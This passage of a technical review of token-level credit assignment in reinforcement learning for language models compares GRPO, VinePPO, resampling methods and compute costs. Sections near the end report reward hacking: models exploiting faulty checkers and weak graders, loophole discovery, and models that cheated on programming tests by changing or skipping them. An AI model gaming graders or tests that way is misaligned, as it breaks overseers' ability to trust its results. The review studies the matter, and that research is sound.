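| 0% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
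| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

The gain became smaller but did not disappear. However, the altered outputs raised and lowered the rewards about equally often. If replay consistently favoured one branch, for example because a leftover file made its tests pass, running more continuations would not correct the error.

A single credit from this method is very noisy. With one run on each side, an action that doesn't affect the outcome still gets +1 or −1 half the time if success and failure are equally likely at that point. In one published example, the agent reads a test file at turn 3 and later fixes the bug, while the alternative branch reads the documentation and fails, so turn 3 gets +1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one such pair does not show that the action caused the success. Because the alternative must differ from the original action, the credit is the advantage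 divided by roughly 1 − π, where π is the model's probability of the original action. The method limits this inflation by leaving out steps where the model was nearly certain. In full training runs of equal duration, the method fixed 41.7% of the bugs and GRPO fixed 36.7%.

*PIVOT* (2026) checks where a run went wrong by restarting it from different steps. It restores failed runs of a small vision-language model in five simulated environments to the step that a solver marks as the turning point, then samples new endings, some of which do better than the original. When the restart is one step later, after the supposed mistake, the improvement collapses in all five environments. The extra time to recover is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two restart points are only one step apart.

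### Credit without going back

Other methods avoid restoring the environment. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train search agents on questions with known answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the run so far and gives the probability of the correct answer. Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The credit for a call is

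δ = log(d before the call / d after the call)

Cutting d from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a credit of 0.69, while cutting it from 5.1 to 5.0 gives 0.02. The credits of a run add up to log(d at the start / d at the end), so extra calls that reveal nothing cannot raise the total. In training, Tao and colleagues spread each credit over a few neighbouring turns, because a search may only help once the agent opens a result. They add the spread credit to the usual GRPO weight.

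This credit measures how much easier the answer became for the frozen model, which may differ from the current agent's chance of success. A page that happens to mention the answer could earn credit even if the agent cannot recognize it as correct. The method also needs an answer that can be written down in advance, which software repair usually lacks. Zhang classifies such scores as proxies unless someone checks them against real continuations. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2% to 35.6%, but this comparison with the untrained model does not show how much of the gain came from the turn credits.

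*TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score only to decide where to resample. It returns to turns after which the correct answer became less probable, tries several alternatives and usually continues a promising one. It then computes credit from the final rewards of the branches. Favouring promising alternatives makes a turn look better than it is under the model's ordinary choices, so *TreeHCA* gives high-scoring branches less weight. It restores only the text when it returns to a turn, which is enough if the search tool keeps no memory of earlier queries and its documents do not change.

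## How much less incidental content is reinforced?

Under uniform credit, much of the reinforcement of incidental content already cancels out, because the same filler words get opposite weights in right and wrong answers. Token-level methods can only reduce what remains.

### What cancels inside a batch

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the probability of every token in a batch of rollouts before and after a single GRPO update. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same weight, but nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of that weight, becoming less probable in correct rollouts or more probable in wrong ones. Correct and wrong rollouts had almost the same shares of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were about equally large. When the update used only the correct rollouts, far fewer tokens moved the wrong way.

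A token can move against its own weight because all tokens share the model's parameters. Write gⱼ for the gradient ∇ log π of token j, Aₖ for the weight of the rollout that contains token k, N for the number of tokens in the batch, and η for the step size. To a first approximation, one update changes the log-probability of token j by

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η/N) Σₖ Aₖ ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩

The inner product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ is positive if making token k more probable also makes token j more probable, and zero if the two don't affect each other. The term with k = j is the token's own push, which always has the sign of its rollout's weight. The other terms come from the rest of the batch and can outweigh the token's own push.

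Cheng and colleagues used the model's last layer to work out which tokens affect each other during training. For two occurrences of the same word o, the inner product of their gradients is roughly the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by (1 − πⱼ(o))(1 − πₖ(o)), where πⱼ(o) and πₖ(o) are the probabilities the model gave the word each time. This second factor is 0.49 if both probabilities were 0.3, and 0.0001 if both were 0.99. Different words usually have little effect on each other, unless they compete for the same place, as "First" and "To start" do. Reinforcing a token therefore mainly affects other occurrences of the same word at places where the model was also unsure.

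To test this, they left selected tokens out of the loss and repeated the update. Low-confidence occurrences of the same word had raised the probability of the token under study in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly selected tokens. They used plain gradient descent because the first step of Adam, the usual optimizer, depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients rather than their sizes. The last-layer approximation predicted the direction of the full update for about 70% of tokens.

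The push that a word receives from a group is thus roughly the covariance between the rollouts' weights and how much the word appears in each of them. Suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct and that four open with "First", independently of the result. The pushes on "First" cancel exactly if two of the four rollouts that open with it are correct, which happens in 36 of the 70 equally likely arrangements, or 51%. In the other 49%, the word gets a net push, which is as likely to be upward as downward. These net pushes cause the random drift calculated earlier for uniform credit.

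*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) derives a similar hidden credit from prefixes shared by several rollouts, but when rollouts overlap little, most tokens still get only the whole answer's credit. The cancellation that Cheng and colleagues describe is less restrictive, because the same word can cancel out even if the text before it differs.

### Which tokens rise

Cheng and colleagues compared two updates to the same model on the same batch, one using only the correct rollouts and the other using ordinary GRPO. With correct rollouts alone, most of the increase in probability went to symbols, determiners and other template words. GRPO shifted the increase towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link reasoning steps. The wrong rollouts contain the same formatting, so penalizing them offsets some of its reinforcement.

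The comparison groups words by part of speech, which is only a rough guide to what matters. For example, a symbol such as a minus sign may decide the answer, while a noun may only restate the question. Leaving out incorrect rollouts also seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. In *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), training on positive weights alone gave an average score 1.3% below GRPO's.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated the value of individual tokens. They sampled 256 continuations with each token in place and 256 from the prefix before it. They then divided the difference in success rates by 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, to compare the token with the model's alternatives. Tokens that GRPO had made more probable had a higher average value than tokens it had made less probable, in both correct and wrong rollouts. The gap was largest among the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy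 and shrank as they added lower-entropy tokens. It grew with batch size and with the number of rollouts per problem, from one to eight. The gap is small enough that the paper plots it in thousandths.

A gap of this kind is expected from any update that raises expected reward. To first order, the gain in expected reward is the sum over tokens of each token's advantage times the change in its log-probability, averaged over rollouts. An update that raises the reward must therefore, on the whole, favour tokens with higher advantages. The gap confirms that GRPO does this without a critic, but it does not show how much the same update changed the probabilities of filler words.

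### When the filter fails

Cancellation requires both correct and wrong rollouts in the same update. When nearly all rollouts in a group succeeded or nearly all failed, the value gap shrank and sometimes turned negative. Putting correct and wrong rollouts into separate updates lowered performance substantially.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) explains why rare successes are a problem. GRPO gives a lone success extra weight even if the model got there by luck. If the model reaches the answer by reasoning with probability p_r, and otherwise hits on it with probability p_g, its success rate is

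p_r + (1 − p_r) p_g

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that reasons its way to the answer 5% of the time and otherwise guesses succeeds about 29% of the time, and about five in six of those successes are guesses. The filter is also weak when only one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, because every habit that appears only in that answer distinguishes it from the other 15.

Common training software weakens the filter further by randomly splitting each batch into several smaller updates, which can separate the rollouts of one problem. Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. They kept all the rollouts of a problem in the same update, and postponed updates until they had enough right and wrong answers to form a balanced batch. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

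| Model | Usual batches | Problems kept together | Right and wrong balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The gain is largest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but much of it comes from stability, because that model's training collapsed with the usual batches. Balancing also discards some rollouts. The results still matter for judging token-level methods, because experiments that compare them with GRPO in randomly split batches use a weakened filter as the baseline.

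### Habits that researchers have counted

A direct test would count incidental content before and after training, with and without token-level credit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that raw counts of a phrase are not enough, because a phrase may be common for good reasons. The review defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need" and recommends comparing against text that serves a similar purpose.

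Singh and colleagues found one such habit by accident. Their checker accepted a boxed answer or, if there was none, the last number in the text. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers, although the box made little difference to the reward. Requiring the box stopped this without lowering accuracy. Random drift should go either way, but this drift went in one direction, so the box is not a clean test of incidental content. Leaving it out may have had a small real advantage under the lenient checker.

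In a more deliberate experiment, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026, *Inherited, Not Invented*) studied the word "wait", which many reasoning models write before they recheck a step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that open with "Wait,", until the model wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not occur once in about three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would become more common.

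The word also disappeared in a control run with a much higher length limit. This control matters because many of the fine-tuned answers hit the original limit and received no reward, so training might have removed the word by favouring shorter answers. The same training method made the neutral opener "Next," 4.8 times as frequent when it was rare, in the runs seeded with "Wait,". When Kou and colleagues seeded "Next," instead, making it common, it fell to 12% of its starting frequency.

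Other recipes with uniform credit had the opposite effect on "wait". In the published training run of OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues trained the same starting model with their own recipe, and after 400 steps the frequency had fallen to 0.81 times its starting level, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the published run. A comparison of credit methods therefore has to keep the rest of the recipe fixed.

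"Wait" is also a poor example of filler, because in at least one model it carried some information about mistakes. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. At the end of training, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 74% of the solutions with an error and 25% of those without. They also considered a "ritual" explanation, in which noisy credit makes useless habits permanent, and compared it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 work on accidental reinforcement. If this explanation is right, larger groups of rollouts should leave fewer rituals, but Kou and colleagues did not test this.

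*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) provides the best evidence that training produces different habits by chance. It reports that separate training runs from the same model on the same data developed distinct ways of writing. Random drift would have this effect, although separate runs may also find different useful ways to reason. The paper also proves that rewarding only correct answers permits unlimited drift from human language, since the reward does not depend on how the reasoning reads. The proof does not show how far models drift in practice. In the experiments, drift was greater than under supervised fine-tuning when the model had to learn something it could not already do.

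More accurate credit would not bring back ordinary phrasing once the model's language has drifted. If a strange phrase has no effect on the chance of success, its advantage is zero, and so is the advantage of the ordinary phrase it replaced. Exact credit would therefore stop the random updates to both phrases without favoring the ordinary one.

### Indirect signs

No published experiment seems to have planted a marker independent of success and compared how often it appears under uniform and token-level credit. The evidence that token-level methods reinforce less incidental content comes from results on accuracy, distance from the starting model and answer length, each of which can also be explained in other ways.

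Accuracy can rise because the updates on useful tokens become less noisy, or because a method keeps training from collapsing, so higher accuracy doesn't show whether filler was reinforced less. VinePPO's lower KL divergence at equal accuracy is better evidence, but a token-level method can also move a model further than GRPO does. When Singh and colleagues added Monte Carlo credit to GRPO, the divergence was about 30 times as large with a high weight on that credit as with a low one. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12% and entropy more than doubled, although the credit still pointed in the right direction when they checked it against separate samples.

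Length is the least reliable of these signs. SSVPO shortened its models' answers, but MCPO, the method in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), made them longer. MiniCPM models averaged 3,275 tokens per answer after MCPO and 1,208 after GRPO. Accuracy tended to improve more in runs where answers lengthened more, so part of the gain may come from avoiding the very short answers that some GRPO runs produced. In the ActFocus experiments, He and colleagues found that answer length changed erratically when training was unstable and smoothly when it was stable, whether the length was rising or falling.

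Answers can also become shorter without token-level credit. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes GR³, which rescales the reward of whole answers to discourage length and still gives every token in an answer the same weight. GR³ shortened answers and often performed better than GRPO.

Accurate credit does not directly shorten answers. A useless step has an advantage of zero, so exact credit neither encourages nor discourages it. To remove padding, a method must either favor shorter answers in some other way or give useless steps less credit than they deserve. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) explicitly does the second, by giving a step more credit when later reasoning uses its information. That may be a good way to get concise answers, but concise answers would not show that the credit was more accurate.

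### A planted-marker test

A direct test could use the following steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on its own answers, right and wrong alike, after adding one of two interchangeable openings to each answer at random. Do the same with two interchangeable phrases just before the final result.
2. Force each phrase in turn and compare success rates. With 5,000 answers per phrase, the standard error of the difference is at most one percentage point.
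3. Train copies of this model with uniform credit and with each token-level method, keeping the number of updates and everything else in the recipe the same.
4. Record the log-odds between the two phrases on held-out problems throughout training.

The average change in the log-odds should be close to zero under both kinds of credit, because the phrases don't affect success. The two kinds should differ in how widely the changes spread over repeated training runs. Uniform credit should make both pairs of phrases drift. With Monte Carlo differences, the opening should drift less, and the late phrases shouldn't drift when the outcome is already decided. A steady change in the average in one direction would indicate a bias, which influence weights like OAR's could introduce.

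Detecting a difference in spread takes many runs. The earlier calculation suggested that nine continuations per prefix would reduce the standard deviation of the drift by a factor of about 2.1. If that is right, and the final log-odds are roughly normally distributed, ten runs per method would detect the difference at the 5% level a little more than half the time, and 20 runs about nine times in ten. Measuring several pairs of phrases in each run would help, although the pairs are not fully independent because they share the same rewards.

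A faster version could use the design of Cheng and colleagues, who applied different updates to the same model and the same batch. A researcher could repeat this on many batches and compare how far each method moves the log-odds of the phrases in a single step, relative to how much the step raises the reward. The comparison should account for the reward gain because a method can reduce drift just by taking smaller steps. However, a single step would not show how habits build up.

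A further set of runs should use random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models became more accurate even though the rewards were unrelated to their answers. One proposed cause is the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one update may change a token's probability. If a probability can grow by at most a fifth, a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1 and a token at 0.01 only 0.002, which favours what the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews this explanation and work attributing the gains to the training recipe and the evaluation. Runs with random rewards would show how much of the change in a marker comes from such side effects.

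### Spillover from useful tokens

Even exact credit would still affect incidental content. It would set Aₖ to zero for every filler token k in the coupling formula, but the terms for useful tokens would remain. For example, if "so" opens a decisive step in one answer, the update also raises the probability of "so" in similar contexts where it makes no difference.

Habits can also spread without any push on the words themselves. Suppose that a model usually writes "thus" after a sound method and "hence" after a faulty one. As training makes the sound method more common, "thus" becomes more common too, although its own advantage is zero everywhere. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 otherwise, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update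 divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's frequency T is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The equation was tested on a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on the quality of the answer and not on a planted trait that correlated with quality. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Finer credit assignment could not have prevented this, because each answer was a single choice, so favoring better answers also changed how often the trait appeared.

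OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Although the reward applied only to training samples with the Nerdy prompt, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, and training on model outputs can reinforce such a habit again. Token-level credit would not have stopped the habit from spreading to other prompts or through training data.

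Token-level credit might have helped to find the cause sooner. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to other answers to the same problem. That comparison does not separate the effect of the word from that of the surrounding text, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Resampling from just before the word would show whether "goblin" itself raised the score or only appeared alongside a style that did. Exact credit would reinforce the word only in the first case.

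Spillover can also go beyond wording. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, for example by changing or skipping them. All scored 0% on the paper's main test of misaligned behaviour, but after testing for deception on three other datasets, the researchers concluded that such cheating causes some misaligned behaviour.

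### Content that earns its reward by an unwanted route

Suppose a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the model otherwise succeeds one time in five. Writing the phrase raises the chance of reward from about 0.2 to 1, so the phrase has an advantage of about +0.8 and is a critical token by the usual definition. Uniform and exact credit reinforce the phrase equally on average, but exact credit does so with less noise, so the model can learn to exploit the grader from fewer rollouts.

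In practice, uniform credit is enough to teach such tricks quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs in which the share of answers that exploited a faulty checker rose from 56.2% to 97.8% after 320 sampled responses. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same changes occurred with all five random seeds. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak grader scored medical answers, and about 39% of the credit it newly awarded at the first checkpoint was undeserved. That share rose by about 25 points during training for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

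Random errors in the reward are much less harmful than consistent ones. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes training a small model on GSM8K with several rewards. A correct checker raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%, and flipping 10% of its verdicts at random did not measurably reduce accuracy. Rewarding only the right format produced that format 97% of the time, but accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs. Random errors average out, as the pushes on filler do, whereas correctly formatted answers consistently earned more under the format reward.

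A model finds a loophole sooner if it stumbles on it more often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes measuring this by multiplying the number of responses per training step by the rate at which the model produces a pattern and the chance that the grader wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears 1% of the time and passes half the time receives about 1.3 undeserved rewards per step. The paper assumes that exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of such rewards. More accurate credit assignment should lower that number, because each rewarded response would carry a clearer signal, but no one seems to have tested this.

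It can be hard to tell whether unwanted content is incidental or was rewarded. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on stories with a judge's scores, its repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 and it sometimes inserted stray characters into its sentences. The paper treats both as attempts to exploit the judge. The stray characters could also be random drift that the judge didn't penalize, and exact credit would then stop reinforcing them. If the judge gave higher scores because of them, exact credit would reinforce them faster.

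Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a remark in each prompt that another person had suggested a certain option. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Soubki and colleagues count this as a trait that the reward did not target. But if a small model's own arithmetic is less reliable than the suggestions, copying the suggested option raises its chance of reward, and accurate credit assignment would reinforce that choice in particular.

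## What does it cost, and would more ordinary samples do as well?

Resampling from the middle of an answer makes credit less noisy, but so does training on more rollouts. The better use of compute depends on how much text each method generates and how much GPU time it takes.

### Tokens needed to resample at every step

Suppose an answer of L tokens has S steps of equal length, and a program samples K continuations at each of the S − 1 boundaries between steps. After step j, a fraction (S − j)/S of the answer is still to come, so a continuation from there has about L(S − j)/S tokens. Over all the boundaries these fractions average one half, and the extra text comes to

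K · L · (S − 1)/2

This leaves out the continuations from the bare prompt, which all rollouts for the same problem can share.

| Length of answer | Steps | Continuations per boundary | Extra tokens | Extra tokens relative to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 40,500 | 40 times |
| 20,000 | 10 | 9 | 810,000 | 40 times |
| 20,000 | 200 | 9 | 17.9 million | 900 times |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 million | 100 times |

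If steps have a fixed length of c tokens, S equals L/c and the total is about KL²/(2c), so an answer twice as long needs four times as many extra tokens. For the six segments and four continuations per cut that Singh and colleagues used, the formula gives extra text ten times the answer's length, or 91% of all generated tokens, which is the share they measured in a training run.

Long answers make full resampling impractical. Kazemnejad and colleagues generated up to 30,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, measuring all 200 steps of one 20,000-token rollout would take about ten minutes. A batch of 512 such rollouts, the number VinePPO used per training step, would take three and a half days.

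### Why VinePPO's overhead was smaller

VinePPO's measured slowdown was much smaller. On MATH, a training step took 380 seconds with RhoMath 1.1B, compared with 80 for PPO, and 583 seconds with DeepSeekMath 7B, compared with 312. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster with the smaller model and 1.51 times faster with the larger one, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer steps, respectively.

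The figures for the larger model are consistent, since taking 2.8 times fewer steps, each 1.9 times as long, cuts the time by a factor of 1.5. For the smaller model, taking 9 times fewer steps, each 4.8 times as long, would cut it by a factor of only 1.9. The reported saving may be larger because the steps before VinePPO overtook PPO were quicker than average.

Short answers explain part of the mild slowdown. The larger model's extra 271 seconds per training step are enough to generate about 8 million tokens, or 16,000 for each of the 512 rollouts. The formula gives about the same number for a 400-token answer with ten reasoning steps. VinePPO probably generated somewhat more than that, because it also saved the time that PPO spends on its critic.

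Generated tokens also take much less GPU time than tokens used for training. A continuation only has to be generated and scored, and the serving program can generate many at once. A training token needs a forward and a backward pass, with intermediate results held in memory. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, gradient updates took 61% of GRPO's time. From their totals, an update took about 2.7 seconds with GRPO and 10 seconds with four continuations per cut, nearly four times as long for about twelve times as many tokens.

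Agent training has less room for this saving. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that sampling rollouts took about 95% of the training time in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, so extra continuations would slow training almost in proportion to the added sampling. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) found that SPO's tree form generated about a third less text than GRPO in ALFWorld but took 7.2 minutes per training step instead of 3.4. The paper attributes the delay to branching one level at a time and to restoring the environment.

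### Credit that needs no extra text

A critic doesn't generate text, but it takes up a lot of memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model it needs 112 GB, which doubles PPO's GPU memory. That is 16 bytes per parameter, four each for the parameter, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. The critic also needs a forward pass to make its predictions and a forward and backward pass to learn. Singh and colleagues tried a much smaller critic, a linear regression on the language model's hidden states, but fitting it still added 23–24% to training time.

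Entropy weights add almost no computation, because the training program already computes the probabilities they depend on. The computation for influence weights varies more. The version of OAR that replaces tokens one at a time runs the model once per token, so a 1,000-token answer requires processing about a million tokens. OAR's gradient version avoids this.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* takes step-level credit from rollouts that GRPO has already sampled. Its λ-GRPO method raised validation accuracy by more than 10% over GRPO on average, in less than half the training steps. In later tests, one of the four models did worse on average than its GRPO counterpart. Zhang describes CARL, which trains only on an agent's high-entropy actions and matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. CARL still has to sample the rollouts, so the reduction in total time would be smaller.

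### What 4.5 times as many rollouts would do

At an undecided prefix, credit from nine continuations per boundary has 4.5 times less variance for a filler token than uniform credit. Averaging over 4.5 times as many ordinary rollouts reduces the variance of the update by the same factor. For a ten-step answer, resampling brings the total text to 41.5 times the length of the original rollout, while the larger group brings it to 4.5 times. The ratio between the two totals is

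S − 1 + 2/K

Resampling therefore needs about nine times as much text for ten steps and about 200 times as much for 200 steps. Changing the number of continuations hardly helps, because the noise reduction and the amount of text rise and fall together.

The gap is smaller in GPU time, because GRPO must also train on the additional rollouts. If time grows in proportion to the number of samples, Singh and colleagues' timings imply that an update with nine continuations at each of five cuts would take about 19 seconds, and a GRPO update with 4.5 times as many rollouts would take about 12 seconds. Resampling would use 5.2 times as many tokens as the larger GRPO update but take only 1.6 times as long. More rollouts also reduce the noise at decisive steps and strengthen the cancellation between right and wrong answers in a batch.

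Continuations become more worthwhile than extra rollouts once the outcome is decided, because a single continuation then removes all the noise in a filler step's credit, which extra rollouts cannot do. This helps a lot when a short answer is settled after three of its ten steps. It helps less in a long answer that stays undecided until late, because most continuations then start from undecided prefixes.

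Kazemnejad and colleagues make a different argument for resampling. They argue that hard problems with checkable answers are scarce and that a model learns nothing more from a problem once it has fitted it, so they would use compute to make each update accurate. More rollouts per problem don't require new problems either, but they may make the model fit the existing ones sooner. VinePPO's higher test accuracy at equal training accuracy supports the argument, but GRPO did not have the same token budget as VinePPO in that experiment.

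### Training runs with equal compute

Singh and colleagues gave every method the same number of generated tokens, 12.25 million for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This allowed 584 updates with GRPO and 50 with Monte Carlo credit using four continuations. The table shows each method's accuracy on MATH problems minus GRPO's, in percentage points, over 12 random seeds for the continuations and 24 for the critic.

| Credit added to GRPO or used in its place | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
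|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Small critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Small critic, reward minus predicted value | +0.7 | −0.7 |

At equal tokens, four continuations also lost by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models and by 9.8 points on GSM8K.

The number of updates may explain much of this gap. Most methods took one Adam step per batch at the same learning rate. Because Adam rescales gradients, 50 steps can move a model much less than 584 steps, even if each one points in a better direction. In small pilot runs, reusing each batch of samples raised the accuracy of the four-continuation method by 7.7 points at equal tokens and lowered GRPO's by 5.9. This suggests that the Monte Carlo runs had too few updates.

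VinePPO trains on each batch of 512 rollouts twice, in mini-batches of 64, so it reuses each set of continuations for many updates. That may be why Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which more continuations per step also made training more time-efficient.

Singh and colleagues tested a variant closer to VinePPO, which uses the value differences alone as the weight and takes four optimizer steps per batch. With answers of up to 768 tokens and the same training time as GRPO, it finished 1.1 points behind GRPO. With one continuation per cut, the gap was also 1.1 points, though that gap could be due to chance. With four continuations it was 3.3 points, and with training on the continuations as well it was 5.2. The VinePPO-style runs differed from the original method, which samples nine continuations at every reasoning step and starts from models already fine-tuned on the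 task.

In the same experiments, choosing problems before sampling seemed to use compute more efficiently. A small critic predicted the model's chance of success on 24 candidate problems, and training mostly used those closest to 50%. At equal training time, this gained 1.0 points with Qwen3-0.6B and 0.5 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of this method, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for gains of this size in other papers.

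### One well-chosen segment

One result on agent tasks favours finer credit. In PROVER, the method of Jung and colleagues, a separate language model compares successful and failed rollouts for the same task and picks a stretch of at most four turns from one success. PROVER restores the states before and after that stretch and samples eight continuations from each. If the success rate is higher after the stretch, PROVER adds the difference to the GRPO weight of the tokens in that stretch. The language model only chooses where to measure, and the credit comes from final rewards.

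The control was GRPO with the same number of extra rollouts and uniform credit. The table gives the average score, in percent, on a search task, a simulated web shop and ALFWorld.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra rollouts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| SPO, chain form | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| SPO, tree form | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

With Qwen3.5-4B, PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more text than GRPO, depending on the task. A training step took 10% longer in ALFWorld and 62% longer in the search task. With segments chosen at random instead of by the judge, the larger model averaged 59.7, about the same as GRPO, so the gain depended on choosing a good segment to measure.

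This is the clearest case so far in which extra rollouts did worse than extra information about credit. But the control probably received few extra rollouts, since PROVER used few. The published spreads also measure variation across repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so some of the gap could be luck in a single run.

PROVER does little about incidental content either. It keeps GRPO's uniform weights and never subtracts credit, so noise can only add to a token's weight. A segment that leaves the value unchanged at 0.5 still gets a bonus 40% of the time. On average, these bonuses favour no particular wording, unless the judge tends to choose segments with a certain style.

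Several smaller comparisons also hold the number of rollouts fixed:

- *d-TreeRPO* (2025) trains diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With 16 completions per problem, credit from a tree of branches beat uniform credit, whether the completions came from the same kind of tree or from independent samples. The gap was largest on puzzles.
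- *TreeAdv* (2026) divides 16 rollouts per question among one, two or four trees. A model already trained to follow instructions did best with one tree, which shares the most text. A base model did best with four, which also used the most tokens.
- *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) derives credit from the model's architecture. Its method reached a best accuracy of 61.7% against 56.2% for GRPO, and all five of its runs beat all five GRPO runs. Both used 16 rollouts per update. A GRPO control with 64 had only one run.

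Samanta and colleagues' restarts from a failed answer, which also kept to about eight rollouts per prompt, had mixed results.

### Hundreds of rollouts per problem

The strongest evidence for sampling more comes from *BroRL* by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025). They took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose scores had stopped rising after 3,000 training steps and continued training it on 64 H100 GPUs. One run kept the original 16 rollouts per problem and the other used 512, both with uniform credit.

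| Rollouts per problem | Further training time | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 123 hours | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |

Larger groups raised generation speed from 36.5 to 72.4 samples per second, partly because the GPUs spent less time waiting for data from memory. The share of samples usable for training rose from 41% to 62%, since a group of 512 is less likely than a group of 16 to be all right or all wrong. Accuracy improved by only a third of a percentage point at equal compute, over more than 10,000 test results. Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the short extra training of an already strong model. The run with 512 rollouts also used fewer problems per step and a higher learning rate, so group size was not the only difference between the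 runs.

Resampling could also gain some of this hardware efficiency, because continuations from the same prefix run in large batches and reuse the computation for that prefix. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with finer-grained credit assignment using the same amount of compute.

Smaller experiments suggest that the benefit of more rollouts levels off. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), going from 1 to 64 rollouts per problem raised test accuracy by 4 to 17 points across six combinations of model and dataset, a modest gain for 64 times the sampling. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) found that using four rollouts per round instead of one cut the rounds needed to reach full training accuracy from about 200 to about 100. This took about twice as many rollouts in total and did not improve test accuracy.

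Zhang notes that no paper systematically compares more rollouts with finer credit at a fixed budget, and conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as runs get longer. The compute formula is evidence against this for resampling at every step, where compute grows with the square of the run's length. The conjecture is more plausible for methods like PROVER, which measure a fixed number of places regardless of length.

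### Adoption and reporting

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, finds that most methods for training language models give every token the same signal by default. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a science and mathematics model trained with limited compute, describes a final stage that uses larger groups of rollouts. GLM-5.2 uses a critic instead. No developer seems to have published a large training run that resamples at every step. VinePPO, which does this, was run on at most eight GPUs.

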